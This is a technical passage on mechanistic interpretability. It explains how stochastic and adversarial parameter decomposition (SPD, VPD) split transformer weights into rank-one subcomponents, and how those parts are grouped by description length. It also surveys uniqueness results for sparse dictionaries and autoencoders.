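*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers, the architecture of language models, which uses attention to move information between tokens. In a transformer, a word's importance can depend on its position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what follows "manager". An importance predictor that looks at one token at a time would treat the two alike, so Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to the predictor.

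One experiment used SPD to decompose a two-layer network that had learned to find an earlier marker token and repeat the token after it. To do this, the position after the marker first has to store which token came before it, and the final position then has to find that position and copy its token. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The decomposed network's final output matched the original's almost exactly, but its first-layer attention pattern did not. The losses compare only the final output, so attention can change in ways that don't affect it.

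Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so few inputs, most of the weights are unused, and training could use the unused pieces to build a new, smaller circuit. They therefore masked only a random selection of layers at a time and kept the original weights in the rest, so a piece could not rely on changes elsewhere.

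SPD found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name, "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's directions in the original GPT-2 sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on the sentence about the other. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still output Tiger Woods.

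The edit supports the claim that these directions matter for the two facts. It is weaker evidence that the 96 pieces form the mechanism, because the evidence for faithfulness comes largely from ablations, and Christensen and Smith also trained on the outputs at r = 0, which Bushnaq and colleagues later avoided doing. Christensen and Smith did not search for the most harmful ablations.

### Searching for the worst mask

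Random masks test average damage, which can be small even when some masks do a lot of damage. In the circle, the output was right on average even though single masks could quadruple or reverse it. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models on random masks alone, they found permitted masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

VPD therefore searches for bad masks during training. It computes how the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs changes with each r, moves every r a little in the direction that increases the divergence, and resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. After a few such moves, the subcomponents and the importance predictor train to lower the divergence that the search has raised. The full loss is

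½ × worst-case reconstruction + ½ × random reconstruction + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10⁷ × leftover

VPD's measure of simplicity includes a frequency term, which adds an extra penalty for subcomponents needed on many inputs. The random term keeps training from stalling early and from favouring extreme masks over ordinary ones. Each masked run applies masks to a random selection of matrices, from one to all of them.

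The leftover is the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Both false decompositions depended on leaving it untested. VPD treats the leftover as another part, with an importance fixed at 0, and lets the search remove any fraction of it. The parts therefore always sum exactly to the network's weights, and the leftover can't contain something the network needs undetected.

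VPD also uses a far more powerful importance predictor than SPD did, an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations from all layers and all positions, including later ones in the text. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it was used on. A predictor of this size could do much of the computation itself through its choice of pieces, as in the circle example, and the mask test is the main protection against this.

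### Why an unlimited search is too strict

An unrestricted search for the worst-case ablation would rule out decompositions that most researchers would accept. In superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still disturb the output slightly. Suppose there are 10,000 inactive circuits and each randomly pushes an output up or down by 0.001. Most of these pushes cancel, so their total is typically about 0.1. But a search can remove every circuit that pushes down and keep the rest, which moves the output by about 5.

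The network tolerates this interference only because it cancels. If the search is allowed to choose masks that make the interference add up instead, each of the 10,000 circuits counts as important on every input, and the description is no longer short. Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to expose systematic flaws, in which one mask changes the output on many inputs. Their example is removing a model's knowledge of biology. The mask for that edit is unrelated to the accidental interference on a sentence about something else, so it is very unlikely to make that interference add up.

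For evaluation, VPD therefore requires the same set of r's to be used for a whole batch of texts. In the example above, a circuit that pushes up on one text is as likely as not to push down on the next, so a single mask can raise the output on 128 unrelated texts by an average of at most about 0.35, instead of 5. Sharing a mask does not reduce the damage from a systematic flaw. In the circle example, removing the leftover quadruples every input along the eight directions, so a shared mask does as much damage as a separate one for each text.

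Training uses a restriction that takes less compute. The r's are separate for each of the 64 places in a batch and each of the 512 positions in a text, but they carry over from one batch to the next while the texts change. The search updates them only three times per batch, so it can adapt little to any one text. The risk is that the subcomponents might change during training in a way that leaves the search stuck and no longer finding harmful masks. The evaluation therefore starts from new r's on every batch and takes more steps.

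### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model they trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the two that convert tokens to vectors and back. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

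VPD began with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. A typical position in a text used 205 of them. The second layer had 848 live subcomponents, compared with 3,709 in the first.

The live subcomponents probably don't add up to the model's weights. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, while 9,972 rank-one pieces have a combined rank of at most 9,972. Trained matrices usually have full rank. If these do, the rest of the weights must lie in pieces that VPD marks as removable on almost every input. This is legitimate if those pieces really are removable, which again depends on the masks.

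The table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks, with the leftover removed in every row except the first. The last column gives the fraction of its original training the model had completed when it reached the loss in that row.

| Weights used | Cross-entropy loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
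| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using about 2% of the live subcomponents gives a loss of 2.94, which is a substantial compression. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an earlier sparse autoencoder that had 16 million latents and recovered 10% of the training when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they warn that the figure is hard to compare across models. The loss in the fourth row is still 0.22 higher than in the second, so the unimportant subcomponents together have some effect.

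How much a subcomponent must contribute to count as important depends on the penalty for using it. At the end of training, the importance and frequency terms added about 0.22 to the loss, or roughly 0.001 for each active subcomponent at each position. If a subcomponent reduces the reconstruction loss by less than about 0.001, leaving it out lowers the total loss. The paper's training advice lists the importance coefficient among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the reconstruction becomes poor, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

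The worst-case results are much weaker than the average ones. With random masks, the KL divergence from the original model was about 0.24. The next table shows the search's results for one shared set of r's on a batch of 128 texts.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has found a way to remove only "unimportant" parts and still make the model's predictions far worse than that uniform guess. After 20 steps the damage is moderate, and the masked model's text isn't complete nonsense. Training with the adversarial loss did help. In an otherwise identical run without it, the model's predictions were much worse when the r's were small, that is, when the masks removed most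 of the unimportant parts.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent does one distinct job, changing it should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as :) and ;-), and found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, and not on the same character in other contexts. They should be inactive on a colon before a list, for example.

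They chose one of the six, uvᵀ, and kept its read direction v. They replaced its write direction u with a multiple of the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The new matrix is

W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

where ô is the "o" direction with length 1 and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, v · x, is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel. The edited model completes emoticons as surprised faces, without any further training.

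For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that trains low-rank adjustments. With 10 training examples, these adjustments disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where the lead researchers work, describes the side effects as similarly low but acknowledges a gap in performance.

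The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The edit also used the first technique they tried, and some of its side effects may come from the layer between the edited matrix and the output. The edit is good evidence that this one subcomponent has a specific function, but it doesn't test whether arbitrary sets of unimportant subcomponents can be removed, which is where the decomposition is weakest.

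### How much robustness to require

If we require too little robustness, explanations of single inputs no longer add up and false decompositions like the circle become possible, but if we require too much, the search rejects short descriptions because of harmless interference. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, and that they don't know whether their own decomposition is robust enough for explanations to add up. They think much higher robustness is achievable, for instance by directing the search towards subcomponents needed for other texts in the same batch.

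Their provisional answer is to require robustness to the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the texts they are likely to use. By this standard, a mask that only a 320-step search can find may not matter. They accept the consequence that inactive circuits are slightly involved in the output. A description that leaves these circuits out is mostly but not completely faithful, which they consider a good trade for making it much shorter.

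The trade-off between a small set of subcomponents and a robust one can be large. In one case study, the model has to close an angle bracket around a pair of letters in a mathematical expression. The researchers fitted new importances to this single prompt to find the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts the bracket. When they tested only the removal of all other subcomponents at once, 14 were enough, but the same 14 failed completely under worst-case masks. For a closely related prediction two positions earlier in the text, the set they found using worst-case masks had 162 subcomponents.

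The small set still seems to include the main route to the answer, since removing two of its 14 subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. The larger set seems to also include what keeps other parts of the network from interfering. Which set counts as the mechanism depends on which ablations one tests.

The size of the parts also affects how strict the test is. If two rank-one subcomponents belong to one larger mechanism, removing them separately is a stricter test than removing them together. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so its search tests them separately even when they would later be grouped together.

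It is also disputed whether the ablation losses help at all in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposes a method that links each rank-one piece to a latent of a sparse autoencoder and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their original matrix, rather than the model's final output. The paper compares this method with VPD on one matrix in each of three language models. On Gemma 2 2B, a language model judge had to pick the one text out of five on which a given piece was not active. It picked correctly 62% of the time for pieces from the new method and 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, for pieces from VPD.

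Cao and colleagues also tried adding VPD's ablation and weight-sum losses to their own method, but left both out because the effects were mixed or negative. Their results are a serious warning about scaling VPD. However, VPD's developers report that the importance penalty and both learning rates need extensive tuning for each new model, which may explain part of VPD's low score. The judge's test also measures whether people could make sense of a piece, not whether the original network uses it. The eight directions of the circle would also be easy to interpret, and without the ablation losses, nothing in the training rules them out.

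## Measuring how simple a part is, and grouping parts into mechanisms

Ablation tests check whether a network still works without a part, but they don't limit the part's size, so the whole network passes every test as a single component. A measure of simplicity rules this out and also helps determine where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

### What rank misses

APD penalised the rank of its components during training. SPD and VPD use only rank-one subcomponents, which are already as simple as possible by that measure, so Bushnaq and colleagues decided in 2025 that SPD didn't need a separate simplicity loss. By 2026 they had changed their minds, because a single rank-one matrix can contain several mechanisms.

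Two rank-one matrices usually add up to a matrix of rank two. But if both read the same direction v, their sum still has rank one:

u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂)vᵀ

The same happens if they write the same direction. Suppose the network needs the first matrix on some inputs and the second on others, but never both at once. Exactly one subcomponent is important on each of these inputs whether the two matrices are merged or separate, so the importance loss is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some VPD decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their reading v · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

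Their clearest example comes from a network that Gibson (2025) designed by hand in *Ping pong computation in superposition*. Its neurons form blocks, and each layer passes the data from one block to another. A large negative bias switches off all the other blocks in the receiving layer. The designer can therefore choose the weights between each pair of blocks freely, and each pair acts as a separate circuit. Eight sending blocks and eight receiving blocks give 64 circuits. If each block is a single neuron, the circuits are the 64 entries of an eight-by-eight weight matrix.

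The eight circuits that start from the same neuron fill one column of this table, and a column on its own is a rank-one matrix, so the table splits into eight rank-one pieces. Whichever circuit is running, the network needs one of these pieces, or one of the 64 single weights if we split the table completely. The other seven weights in the column make no difference, because the bias has switched off the neurons they write to. The importance loss therefore gives no reason to prefer 64 pieces to eight, or the eight columns to the eight rows, which work just as well.

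The example shows that rank can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks. Gibson's construction runs exactly one circuit at a time and doesn't extend directly to several.

### A penalty on frequent use

VPD's frequency loss gives training a reason to separate such circuits. If a subcomponent is important at s positions in a batch of text, the loss adds

s × log₂(1 + s)

One part used 500 times adds about 4,484, and two parts used 250 times each together add about 3,986. The importance loss is 500 in both cases. In the 64-circuit network, if all circuits run equally often over 6,400 positions, the eight columns add about 61,700 in total and the 64 single weights add about 42,600.

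A split lowers the loss only if the network needs the resulting pieces at different times. In VPD's training code, the importance and frequency terms together are proportional to

s + ½ s log₂(1 + s)

Suppose two circuits are each needed at 250 positions. Separating them lowers this total if they share fewer than about 40 of those positions, or 16%.

The formula penalizes each use of a common part more than each use of a rare one. With VPD's coefficients and batches of 32,768 positions, the penalty per use is 0.0003 for a part used once per batch and 0.0017 for a part used at every position. Because s counts uses per batch, doubling the batch size adds about 0.0001 to the penalty per use for all but the rarest parts. The analyst therefore has to treat the batch size, like the coefficient, as part of the definition of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting with a frequency coefficient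 half as large as the importance coefficient. When the frequency coefficient was too low, they tended to get fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

### Why frequent parts might need more bits

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they also motivate it with an argument about description length. A computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits, so a stored part differs slightly from the ideal one. The argument has four steps:

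1. With b bits per number, the storage error has a size of about δ = a₁ × 2⁻ᵇ, where a₁ is a constant.
2. The error does no harm where the part is unimportant. At each position where the part is important, the error raises the KL divergence from the original output by about a₂δⁿ, for some constant a₂ and whole number n.
3. The total damage over the batch is s × a₂δⁿ. To keep it below a tolerance ε, b has to be greater than (1/n) × log₂ s plus a constant.
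4. Every use of the part adds its weights to the description of that input. Over the batch, the part therefore adds s × b bits per number, which includes a term proportional to s log₂ s.

The actual loss adds 1 inside the logarithm for numerical stability. The paper does not specify n. If the unrounded parts reproduce the output exactly, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero before rounding and grows with the square of a small error, so n is 2. A part used four times as often then needs one more bit per number.

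The argument assumes that the same error is equally harmful in every part and at every position, which is unlikely in a real network. The fourth step is more doubtful, because in an ordinary two-part code the sender transmits the dictionary only once. With n = 2, frequency-dependent precision would then take 4.5 bits per number for one part used 500 times, and a total of 8.0 bits for two parts used 250 times each, so the precision argument would favour keeping the circuits merged.

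The frequency loss gives the opposite result because it counts the weights again at every use. This makes sense if a separate reader studies each input and has to receive all the weights involved, but such a reader wouldn't need weights precise enough for 500 inputs. The derivation gives a plausible reason for a penalty that grows slightly faster than s, but it doesn't show that this penalty is the length of one consistent code. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident their choice is optimal.

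### Grouping by description length

A mechanism may have a rank above one or span several matrices, so someone has to put the subcomponents together. In the SPD experiments, the researchers knew the mechanisms of their toy networks and could identify the groups themselves. For VPD, they wrote a clustering algorithm that looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

cost = sum over all groups of sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ)

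Here k is the number of groups, rᵢ is the rank of group i, and sᵢ is the number of positions where at least one member of the group is important. The algorithm takes the rank to be the number of subcomponents in the group. By default, a subcomponent counts as important if its causal importance is above 0.01.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by imagining two kinds of reader. One wants explanations for a whole dataset and receives the full list of groups at the start. After that, naming each active group takes log₂ k bits. The other wants an explanation of a single input and has no list, so the sender has to transmit the weights of every active group, and each rank-one piece adds α to the description length. Larger groups mean the first reader receives fewer names, but the second receives more irrelevant weights.

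The formula has the same form as APD's description length, but α here sets the importance of one reader relative to the other, whereas in APD it was the number of bits for an attribution.

### When two parts merge

Take two rank-one parts that are each important at s positions, and let c be the chance that one is important given that the other is. Kept apart, they cost

2s × (log₂ k + α)

Merged, they have rank two and are important wherever either one was, which is at (2 − c)s positions. If k is large, removing one group barely changes log₂ k, so the merged cost is about

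(2 − c)s × (log₂ k + 2α)

Solving for α gives the same merging threshold as in APD. The merged cost is lower when

α < c/(1 − c) × log₂(k)/2

With k = 10,000, the threshold is 6.6 for a pair with c = 0.5 and 26.6 for a pair with c = 0.8. Setting α to 5 merges both pairs, while setting it to 10 merges only the second.

(Readers who check the paper's general merging formula should note that it contains a count sᵢⱼ, defined earlier in the paper as the number of positions where *both* groups are important. The formula only works if sᵢⱼ is the number where *either* is. Otherwise merging two groups that are never used together would appear to remove their entire cost.)

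α is hard to set by counting actual bits. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix has 1,536 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 8 bits each. With α that high, two parts would merge only if they coincided more than 99.9% of the time. The cost function also uses the same α for every piece, even though a rank-one piece of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair of groups at a time. Always merging the best pair could lead to a poor final grouping, so the algorithm ranks the pairs and chooses among them at random, favoring better pairs. With the paper's settings, it chooses the best pair about 18% of the time and one of the best five about 63% of the time. It continues until a single group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the description length. Because the choices are random, two runs on the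 same subcomponents can produce different groups.

One odd consequence of the cost function is that merging two unrelated parts can lower it if both are rare. Every merge reduces k and so shortens the names of all groups, by 0.00014 bits each when k is 10,000. With 205 active subcomponents, this saves about 0.03 bits per position. If two unrelated parts are each important at 0.1% of positions and never together, merging them with α = 5 adds only 0.01 bits per position in extra weights, which is less than the saving. The simplified rule above leaves out this effect because it treats log₂ k as constant. A code that gave rarer groups longer names would remove the incentive to merge in this case.

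Very common parts cause a different problem. Suppose two parts are each important at 95% of positions, independently. Then c is 0.95, and the rule merges them for any α below about 126. Grouping them shortens the description, but their frequent overlap isn't evidence that they do the same job.

### Does shared use identify mechanisms?

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposes grouping subcomponents by the correlation between their importance values instead. The two independent parts that are almost always on have zero correlation, which would give no direct reason to group them. The method recovered the known mechanisms of synthetic networks. In small language models, it found groups that span layers and seem to track prominent entities or verb tense. The paper presents these groups as hypotheses for later causal tests.

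In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten ways of measuring whether two subcomponents belong together, using 20 published SPD and VPD decompositions of toy networks with one to three layers. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the expected groups and around 0 for a random grouping.

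| Measure of similarity | Score |
|---|---|
| Shared importance, using the exact values | 0.99 |
| Shared importance, counting values above 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Shared importance, counting values above 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Similar effects on the output (Fisher) | −0.01 |

Mayner had predicted that the Fisher measure, which compares how changes to each part would affect the output, would do best. Shared importance clearly did better, but its score was lower with a threshold of 0.01, the default in VPD's clustering. The drop varied a lot between networks, and its 95% confidence interval is 0 to 0.68.

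This test favoured shared importance in one respect, because the expected groups combined parts that handle the same input in different layers, and the network tends to need those parts on the same examples. Mayner also gave every method the correct number of groups for these scores. The scores therefore support grouping parts by shared use, but they don't show that the description-length formula would stop merging at the right point.

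For the 67-million-parameter language model, nobody knows the correct groups, so Mayner measured how well a limited number of groups preserved the model's predictions. A count of 1,024 groups worked best among the four counts with valid results, which ranged from 512 to 4,096. At that count, shared importance did better than the two main alternatives, which use gradients. In one example, the model has to continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Keeping only the groups selected by shared importance restored 99.9% of the difference in log-probability between the model with all groups off and with all groups on. The groups selected by the other two methods restored almost none of it, although removing them generally disturbed unrelated text less.

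Grouping subcomponents by shared use can miss a mechanism that acts at more than one position. Attention matches a query at one token to a key at an earlier token, so the subcomponents that produce them may belong to a single mechanism without ever being important at the same position. VPD's clustering compares importances only within a position, so it can't detect this connection. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

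They also concede that they didn't sweep α carefully, so their groups may not be the best available. They considered this a low priority because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses. The choice of α therefore has little effect on their published case studies, but it matters for any claim about how many mechanisms the model has.

### Short weights and simple computations

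All these measures describe weights, and a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues concede. The two descriptions can differ in length wherever a nonlinear function combines several parts. Suppose a rank-one piece of an MLP layer's first matrix writes to a single neuron that no other active piece affects. Its effect is easy to describe as one number passed through one nonlinear function. Another piece may write to all 3,072 neurons, along with dozens of other active pieces. Each neuron's response then depends on their sum, so we can't work out the second piece's effect without knowing the others. Yet both pieces have rank one, and if the network uses them equally often, every measure in this section gives them the same value.

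To see how common such entanglement is, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly pairs of subcomponents interact in the MLP layers. A pair's score is the overlap in the neurons they write to, multiplied by the overlap in when they are important and strongly active. The scores are scaled so that a subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1. In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between members of the same group or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others.

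This pattern is encouraging for anyone who hopes to study the groups separately, but it partly follows from how the groups were made, because overlap in use also determines which pieces the algorithm groups together. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which the researchers take as a possible sign that its decomposition is faulty. They describe the score as crude, and it doesn't measure how much an interaction changes the model's output.

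Their case studies have a similar gap. The graphs show how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones on a given prompt, but they leave out the functions that turn one activation into the next, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The frequency loss corrects one known failure of rank, and they expect there may be others they haven't found.

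## When the objective has only one solution

Even when every term and coefficient of a loss is fixed, more than one decomposition may minimise it. Whether there is only one depends mostly on whether the data include inputs that need one part without the others. This is a mathematical question, separate from whether training finds a decomposition that minimises the loss.

### Two inputs and an identity matrix

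A two-by-two identity matrix maps an input x = (a, b) to itself. We split the matrix into two rank-one pieces that sum to it and count the average number of pieces needed per input. A piece uvᵀ is not needed when v · x is zero, because removing it then does not change the output.

Let a and b occur together with probability q, with independent magnitudes, and otherwise one at a time. If we split the matrix along its axes, one piece reads a and the other reads b. An input then needs one piece when one number is present and two when both are:

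1 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 1 + q

If we rotate the pieces by 45 degrees, each one depends on a mixture of a and b, and almost every input needs both pieces, so the average is 2 per input. Pieces aligned with the axes use 1 − q fewer per input on average. The difference is 0.9 when q is 0.1 and 0.1 when q is 0.9. When both numbers are always present, the difference is zero, and the loss is the same for every pair of pieces that a change of basis can produce.

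For any q below 1, the axes are the only optimum, provided a and b each sometimes occur alone. For just one piece to be needed when only a is present, the other must not respond to a. By the same argument for b, one piece must not respond to b. A piece that responded to neither would be zero, so one piece responds only to a and the other only to b.

Now suppose that a never occurs without b, as "bird" never occurs without "animal". For any number t, the following two pieces sum to the identity:

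(a, b) → (a, −ta) and (a, b) → (0, ta + b)

Inputs with b alone need only the second piece, and inputs with both numbers need two pieces, whatever t is. The loss therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, even though the two numbers don't always occur together.

The best solution also depends on the magnitudes of a and b. Suppose they are always equal when they occur together, and each is equally likely to occur alone. The pair that maps (a, b) to (a − b, 0) and (b, b) then needs only its second piece on joint inputs, because a − b is zero. It averages 1.5 − 0.5q pieces, which is less than the 1 + q for the split along the axes when q exceeds one third. The mirror-image pair, (0, b − a) and (a, a), does equally well, so above that threshold the loss has two best solutions, and neither is the axis split.

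Bushnaq and colleagues put an identity matrix inside the five-input superposition network. An exact count shows that some ways of splitting this matrix are better than others. Each of the two pieces can output zero for a different one of the five input directions, so only one piece is needed when either of those inputs is on alone. But if all inputs are equally common, the ten possible pairs of directions are equally good. In the larger network, with 40 inputs in ten dimensions, at least 848 million splits are equally good.

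Treating the whole group as the unit is one way to restore uniqueness. Braun and colleagues do this when they argue that APD should learn a linear map as a single component. This works cleanly when the pieces are always used together. When q is 0.9, the axes are the unique best split into rank-one pieces, and whether to merge them depends on the coefficient that sets the penalty on larger groups.

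### Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries

Mathematicians studied a similar question for sparse dictionaries long before SAEs became popular. Suppose every data point has the form y = Aa, where the columns of A are m directions and the code a has at most k non-zero entries. If another dictionary B also reproduces every data point exactly with k-sparse codes, must B be the same as A? Its columns can always be in a different order. They can also have different scales, since doubling a column and halving its coefficients gives the same data points.

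In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that B is otherwise the same as A under three conditions:

1. Every data point is exactly a sum of at most k columns of A.
2. Two different k-sparse codes never produce the same data point, which means that any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. This is called the spark condition.
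3. The data contain enough sufficiently varied examples of every possible combination of k columns.

The proof is short when k is 1. Each column of A must be a multiple of some column of B. If two columns of A were multiples of the same column of B, they would be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. The columns therefore match one to one. For larger k, the data points that share a combination of columns span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough examples, B must have a matching subspace for each combination, and a lemma then shows that the columns match too.

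Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein had proved an earlier version in 2006 that also put conditions on the rival solution. The rival's dictionary had to satisfy the spark condition too. In both solutions, each code had to have exactly k non-zero entries, and the codes had to use every combination at least k + 1 times and avoid coincidental linear dependencies. Hillar and Sommer removed these conditions on the rival, which makes the theorem much more useful because nobody can check the properties of a solution they haven't seen.

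Both versions can require enormous amounts of data. With ten columns and two active at a time, there are 45 combinations, and three random examples of each are enough. An SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, so 41 examples of each would take about 10⁹⁸ data points. Fewer examples may be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that when a dictionary has only as many directions as the data have dimensions, the number of random samples needed for uniqueness grows like n log n, where n is the number of dimensions. This result doesn't cover superposition, which needs more directions than dimensions.

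The conditions are doubtful for SAEs, and more so for methods that test weights by ablation:

| Condition | Sparse autoencoders | Ablation losses |
|---|---|---|
| The data are exact sums of a few directions | SAEs leave a reconstruction error, and some features may not be single directions | The masked network only approximates the original output |
| At most k parts are active | The analyst sets k or a price for activity, while the real number varies by input | The penalty lets training accept more error in return for fewer parts |
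| Different codes give different data | Nobody can check every combination in a large dictionary | Nonlinear functions and backup circuits let different parts produce the same output |
| Every combination occurs | Some features exclude or imply each other | Some circuits may always run together |

Another difference is that the theorems concern data that are linear in the dictionary, whereas a network's output depends on its weight pieces through many layers of nonlinear functions. Even if a network's activations met all four conditions, the theorems would not apply directly to a loss that compares outputs.

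The pentagon of directions in the five-input superposition network shows how easily the spark condition fails. If only one input is ever on, the condition requires any two directions to be independent, which they are. If two inputs can be on together, it requires any four to be independent, which is impossible in a plane. A hidden vector can then be written as a linear combination of any two of the five directions, so we can't tell which inputs were on even if we know the dictionary.

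### Newer results for sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some SAE dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs with the same dictionary could therefore activate different latents on the same input.

They also prove a positive result that doesn't require checking every combination of directions. Two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet four conditions. First, the directions of the latents active on either of two independently chosen inputs must be close enough to perpendicular that adding them up roughly preserves the length of the code. Second, no two latents may always be active together. Third, the active values must vary enough. Fourth, the reconstruction error must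 stay below ε on almost every input. The remaining difference between the two SAEs goes to zero as ε does.

This is the most relevant theorem for current SAEs, because researchers can measure how nearly perpendicular the directions are. Its main weakness in practice is the condition on error. The best SAE of Nelson and colleagues reached a mean squared error of 0.001 on artificial data made from exact sparse sums, but the lowest error on activations from the language model Pythia-160M was 0.148. The theorem also assumes that the two SAEs being compared have the same number of latents and the same limit on how many are active, so it doesn't determine what either number should be.

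*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) addresses the number of latents more directly. It gives conditions under which the data determine the smallest set of features that explains them, even when the number of features is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. These conditions require each data point to contain only a limited number of features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines when the minimum of the SAE loss recovers the true features, apart from their order and some unused latents. Its analysis assumes that all features occur independently and equally often, which is far from true of text.

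*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that an SAE can still reconstruct activations whose features violate these assumptions, so a good reconstruction doesn't confirm any of them.

There seems to be no comparable uniqueness theorem for parameter decomposition. The argument for k = 1 carries over to the first matrix of the superposition network if only one input is on at a time and ablations must leave the hidden vector unchanged. If each input needs exactly one piece, that piece must produce the input's column of the matrix. Two inputs can't share a piece, because their columns would then be parallel, and the columns here point to different vertices of a pentagon. Each piece must also output zero on every input that doesn't need it. The pieces are therefore the columns, and no other solution is as good. This proof covers only one matrix and assumes zero error, so it doesn't establish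 uniqueness for VPD on a language model.

A more closely related method, *NObSP* (2026), splits a trained network's output into contributions from each input variable. Once the analyst has chosen the calibration data and a baseline, the split is provably unique if the outputs that one variable can produce don't overlap with those that the others can produce. If they do overlap, the method picks the solution with the smallest norm, so the answer is still unique, but because of this convention rather than the network.

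### Circuits that run almost all the time

The circuits most worth understanding may be active on many tokens, but parameter decomposition separates parts by finding inputs where some of them are idle. Bushnaq has replied to this concern that frequent use alone does not stop the method. In the 67-million-parameter language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens, especially the previous one. One is important at 96.7% of positions and the other at 99.8%. Removing the first sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

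These two subcomponents are in different matrices, so VPD did not have to separate them. Bushnaq expects difficulty when many circuits in the same layer are used at every position. If the circuits are even occasionally unused, and not always at the same time, separating them should still lower the loss.

A calculation shows by how much. Suppose two rank-one circuits in a matrix are each needed at a fraction p of positions, independently. Kept separate, they need 2p pieces per position on average. If two pieces each contain a mixture of both circuits, both pieces are needed whenever either circuit is, which takes 2(2p − p²). The saving from separating them is

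2p(1 − p)

The saving is 0.058 pieces per position both for circuits used 3% of the time and for circuits used 97% of the time. At VPD's highest penalty per use, about 0.0017, the saving for the common circuits lowers the loss by only 0.0001. The KL divergence under random masks is about 0.24, so training could easily fail to find such a small improvement. Bushnaq admits to not knowing whether the method could separate two very common circuits in practice, and accepts that circuits whose use is perfectly correlated are an exception even in theory.

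The reply therefore answers the objection in principle for circuits that are sometimes idle, but it gives little assurance when several common circuits share a matrix.

### Backups and cancelling parts

Uniqueness also fails when a network has two ways to produce the same output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves a related result with a small example. A primary unit P and a backup B together contribute

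P + (1 − P)B

to an output. Normally both have the value 1, and B makes no difference because P already supplies everything. A third unit, N, is never used. B and N have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone, namely none. But if P is removed, B supplies the whole output and N still does nothing. No method that relies only on those three measurements in the intact network can tell the backup from the idle unit.

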